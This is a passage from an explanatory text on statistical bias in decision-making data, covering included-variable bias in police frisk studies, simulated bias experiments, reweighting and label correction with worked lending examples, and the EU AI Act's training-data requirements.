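Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this error included-variable bias. It is the opposite of omitted-variable bias, in which the analyst leaves out a fact that justifies part of the gap. They propose estimating each person's risk from all the recorded facts, then comparing people with equal risk.

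They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. How unequal this looks depends on the comparison:

| What the analyst holds equal | Black and Hispanic pedestrians' odds of a frisk, relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
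| All recorded circumstances | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

The second comparison understates the gap because it controls for factors such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. The third gives a larger gap than the raw figures because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians).

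Jung and colleagues checked the method on artificial data in which the simulated officers ignored race but reacted to irrelevant circumstances. At equal risk, Black pedestrians' true odds of being frisked were 1.6 times those of white pedestrians. The comparison that held every circumstance equal showed almost no difference, while the risk-based estimate was very close to the true figure.

Officers may also have noticed things they did not write down. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if an unrecorded fact tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even then, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians with equal risk. This kind of check shows how strong an unrecorded fact would have to be to explain the gap, but it cannot identify that fact.

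The method requires records of each person's group, the decision made about them and the result. It works best when the decision has one measurable aim, such as finding a weapon in a frisk. It works less well for hiring, where an employer may want several things from a new worker.

### Checking the label

To test a label, an analyst needs a second measure of what the label is supposed to represent, at least for a sample of people in each group. The bank whose staff entered late payers as defaulters could compare its loan table with the original payment ledger. Of B's 400 recorded defaults, 100 are false, so a random check of 100 would find about 25 errors, while the same check of A's would find none. The health-cost study used illness as its second measure.

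Such a check can take little work, but outsiders rarely have access to the underlying records. The second measure may also share the label's fault. For example, people who seldom see a doctor have both low medical costs and few diagnoses, so comparing the two would understate the problem. Similarly, two supervisors who work together may share a prejudice.

The bank whose borrowers earn unequal wages would pass all of these tests, because it has plenty of cases, its features explain the difference in repayment, and its labels match its repayment records. People still disagree about whether accurate predictions of an unequal world are fair, and no further test of the data can settle that.

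### Experiments with known faults

Researchers can make artificial data, insert a fault and watch its effects. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) presents a generator for such data. It gives each simulated person a group, a resource such as skill or salary, a neighbourhood and a true result. Researchers can lower one group's resource or true result, to represent real disadvantage, or change only the recorded values. They can also delete a column or remove some of a group's better-off members.

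The main experiments introduced one fault at a time, at increasing strength, and compared models trained with and without the group column. They also tested forcing the groups' selection rates to match. The simulations modeled bank loans and college admissions by test score.

| Inserted fault | Ordinary model | Model without the group column | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past disadvantage really lowers B's skills | All gaps grow | No improvement | Selection gap closes, accuracy falls, several other gaps grow |
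| The test understates B's skills | Little unfairness, slightly less accurate | Unfair on every measure, and less accurate | Gaps close |
| Past disadvantage really lowers B's repayment | All gaps grow | Selection gap closes | Much as in the first row |
| Records understate B's repayment | Unfair and less accurate when judged by true repayment | Gaps close | Gaps close |

Deleting the group column made no difference in one case, hurt in another and helped in the other two. A model given the group can learn that a score of 55 from B means the same as 65 from A, but a model without the column can't make that adjustment. When the bias was in the repayment records, deletion worked because the other features contained no information about the group. Real data usually contain proxies for the group, so deletion is unlikely to work as well there.

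The last two rows are particularly hard to tell apart because the recorded data look much the same. Forcing equal approval rates among good borrowers also failed when the records were wrong, since it relied on the false label to identify good borrowers. Forcing equal selection rates avoided this problem by ignoring the label, but Baumann and colleagues warn that it worked so well partly because the fault they studied was a simple shift that affected everyone in the group alike.

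Faults can also reinforce each other. Baumann and colleagues note that omitting a relevant fact can enlarge a gap that another bias has caused, but does not generally create one on its own. The same is true of having too few cases from a group if those cases are otherwise typical.

Adriaensen and colleagues used a similar generator to test a repair that requires the analyst to describe the suspected fault, such as staff entering 20% of B's repayments as defaults. The program then searches for true results that this fault would have turned into the recorded ones. When the researchers supplied the correct percentage, the model was nearly as accurate and as fair as one trained on clean data. This held for false labels, mismeasured features and features shaped by past disadvantage.

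They also combined false labels with a real difference between the groups. Other repairs pushed the selection gap to zero, removing the real difference along with the error, while their method removed mainly the error. It worked best when the assumed rate of false labels matched the true 30%, although small mistakes in that rate did little harm. The advantage therefore depends on outside information about the false labels, which the researchers had because they had inserted the labels themselves.

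Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed simulator in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*. It represents a whole loan application process with two groups and lets researchers test models that keep learning as new applications arrive.

### Repairing the sample

The simplest way to repair selection bias is to collect new data that covers the people missing from the original data. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted the ratings of book reviews. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and their results suggest that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error for both groups, because each model had fewer cases to learn from.

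If the data cover everyone but in the wrong proportions, an analyst can weight each case:

*weight = 1 / probability of inclusion*

Suppose the bank that digitised the mining town's files has 10,000 borrowers from group B, 7,500 in the city and 2,500 in the town. It digitised 500 files from each place.

| Place | Chance of inclusion | Weight | Repaid in the data | Repaid after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
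| City | 1 in 15 | 15 | 400 of 500 | 6,000 of 7,500 |
| Mining town | 1 in 5 | 5 | 200 of 500 | 1,000 of 2,500 |
| **Total** | | | **600 of 1,000 (60%)** | **7,000 of 10,000 (70%)** |

Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. By a standard approximation, these 1,000 weighted files are about as informative as 800 files drawn evenly. If the city's chance of inclusion had been 1 in 150, each of its files would have counted 150 times, and a few unusual borrowers could have distorted the estimate. Weighting also fails if the chance of inclusion depends on something nobody recorded, such as a loan officer's impression. It cannot help if the chance is zero, because there are no cases to weight.

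Lenders can avoid giving any applicant a zero chance of acceptance by accepting some at random. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people a year because its model gives them a 50% chance of repaying. A default loses 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, so a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 60%. The bank now lends to 100 of these people, chosen at random. If the model is right, about 50 repay and the bank loses the equivalent of the profit on 25 repaid loans. If 70 repay, it gains the same amount and learns that it has been refusing good customers. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a 70% repayment rate is just enough to show that the true rate is above 60%. Each of these loans gets a weight of 10 in the next model's training data, because each applicant had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen.

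Defaulting also harms borrowers, so a bank might limit the experiment to small loans. In other settings, a lottery would be indefensible. A court cannot release dangerous defendants to see what they do, so researchers rely on differences between lenient and strict judges.

### Recording the missing fact

When a hidden variable causes the gap, recording it can narrow the gap without making predictions worse for anyone else. Chen and colleagues proved that if the noise differs between groups, a model without additional information can equalize expected errors only by adding avoidable ones. The lender with an error floor of 24% for group B could match the groups' error rates only by making its predictions for group A much worse. In medicine, this would mean deliberately misjudging some patients' risk.

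The benefit of adding new data depends on how much it reveals about people whom the old data misjudged. In the lending studies described earlier, bank account data and rent payments each led to only slightly more approvals. A company also has to collect and check the new data, and applicants lose some privacy. A trial on a few hundred people can show whether the data is worth having before the company requests it from everyone.

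### Repairing labels and limiting gaps

If a label measures the wrong thing, replacing it can be cheap and effective. Changing the label of the health-cost algorithm, for example, removed most of the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same scores. This repair is possible only if the organisation has a better measure or can afford to collect one.

If the label measures the right thing but contains errors, people can correct them. Adriaensen and colleagues used celebrity photographs in which annotators had inconsistently labelled whether each person's mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels improved the model's F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 10.18%. Their method achieved part of this gain without cleaning the whole data set. It worked much better when it allowed for three features associated with the errors (smiling,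 high cheekbones and a blurred image) than when it allowed for only one.

An organisation that cannot check every label can check a sample and correct the total. The bank with false defaults might find that staff had entered one in seven of B's repaid loans wrongly:

*true rate = recorded rate / (1 − share of repayments entered as defaults) = 60% / (6/7) = 70%*

If the bank instead assumed that staff had got a quarter of them wrong, its estimate would be 80%, and it would lend to people who could not repay. The formula also assumes that staff entered no real defaults as repayments.

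Adriaensen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on prejudice from real people. In earlier research, researchers had primed annotators in a way that biased them against male students, then asked them to read students' files and predict whether each student would pass an exam. Models trained on these predictions with a correction for the known bias predicted the students' actual results better than models with other repairs, but worse than a model trained on the actual results. Testing the models against the annotators' biased predictions instead made the other repairs wrongly appear better, so a company that checks a repair against its old labels may choose the wrong one.

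A third option is to limit the gap between groups directly, usually by giving each group its own cut-off. This works with any finished model and does not require finding the cause. In many of Baumann and colleagues' simulations, requiring equal selection rates reduced accuracy more than other fairness rules did. Equalising approval rates among good applicants often reduced accuracy only slightly, but it widened other gaps. In the United States, separate cut-offs also raise the problem of disparate treatment.

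Some limits have perverse effects. Suppose a bank must ensure that approved borrowers from groups A and B repay at the same rate, and 80% of its many approved borrowers from A repay. Group B has 300 applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and 100 with a 95% chance. If the bank approves all 400, B's repayment rate is about 84%, which breaks the rule. The bank can comply by refusing the 100 best applicants from B. Baumann and colleagues cite a proof that a profit-maximising decision-maker under such a rule will sometimes do this.

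### A repair aimed at the wrong source

The bank with false defaults might misdiagnose its problem as a shortage of data. Its records show that 600 of 1,000 borrowers from B repaid, although 700 did. If it gives every record from B ten times the weight, it has 6,000 repayments in 10,000, which is still 60%. If it collects 9,000 more records from the same staff, it will again find a rate of about 60%, but the margin of error will shrink from three percentage points to one, so the bank will be more confident in the wrong figure.

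It could also try to equalise error rates. Suppose the model can recognise late payers by their payday, which falls after the loan's due date, and so predicts every recorded result correctly. Its error rate against the records is then zero in both groups, and there appears to be nothing to repair. According to the ledger, however, the model wrongly rejects 100 of B's 700 good borrowers, or 14%, and none of A's. Correcting the 100 labels would solve the problem without any weighting or separate cut-offs.

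### What EU law requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to develop and test "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and education. Under the version on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures to prevent and reduce them, and identify gaps in the data.

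These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared.

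Testing for bias often requires data on race, religion or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, subject to safeguards. The permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. It takes effect before the main duties so that companies can prepare.

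The requirements for representative, complete and error-free data correspond roughly to selection bias, hidden variables and false labels. But the hospital's cost records were accurate, as are the records of the bank whose borrowers earn unequal wages. Checking that every entry is correct would not reveal a problem in such cases, so the duty to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination is more important.
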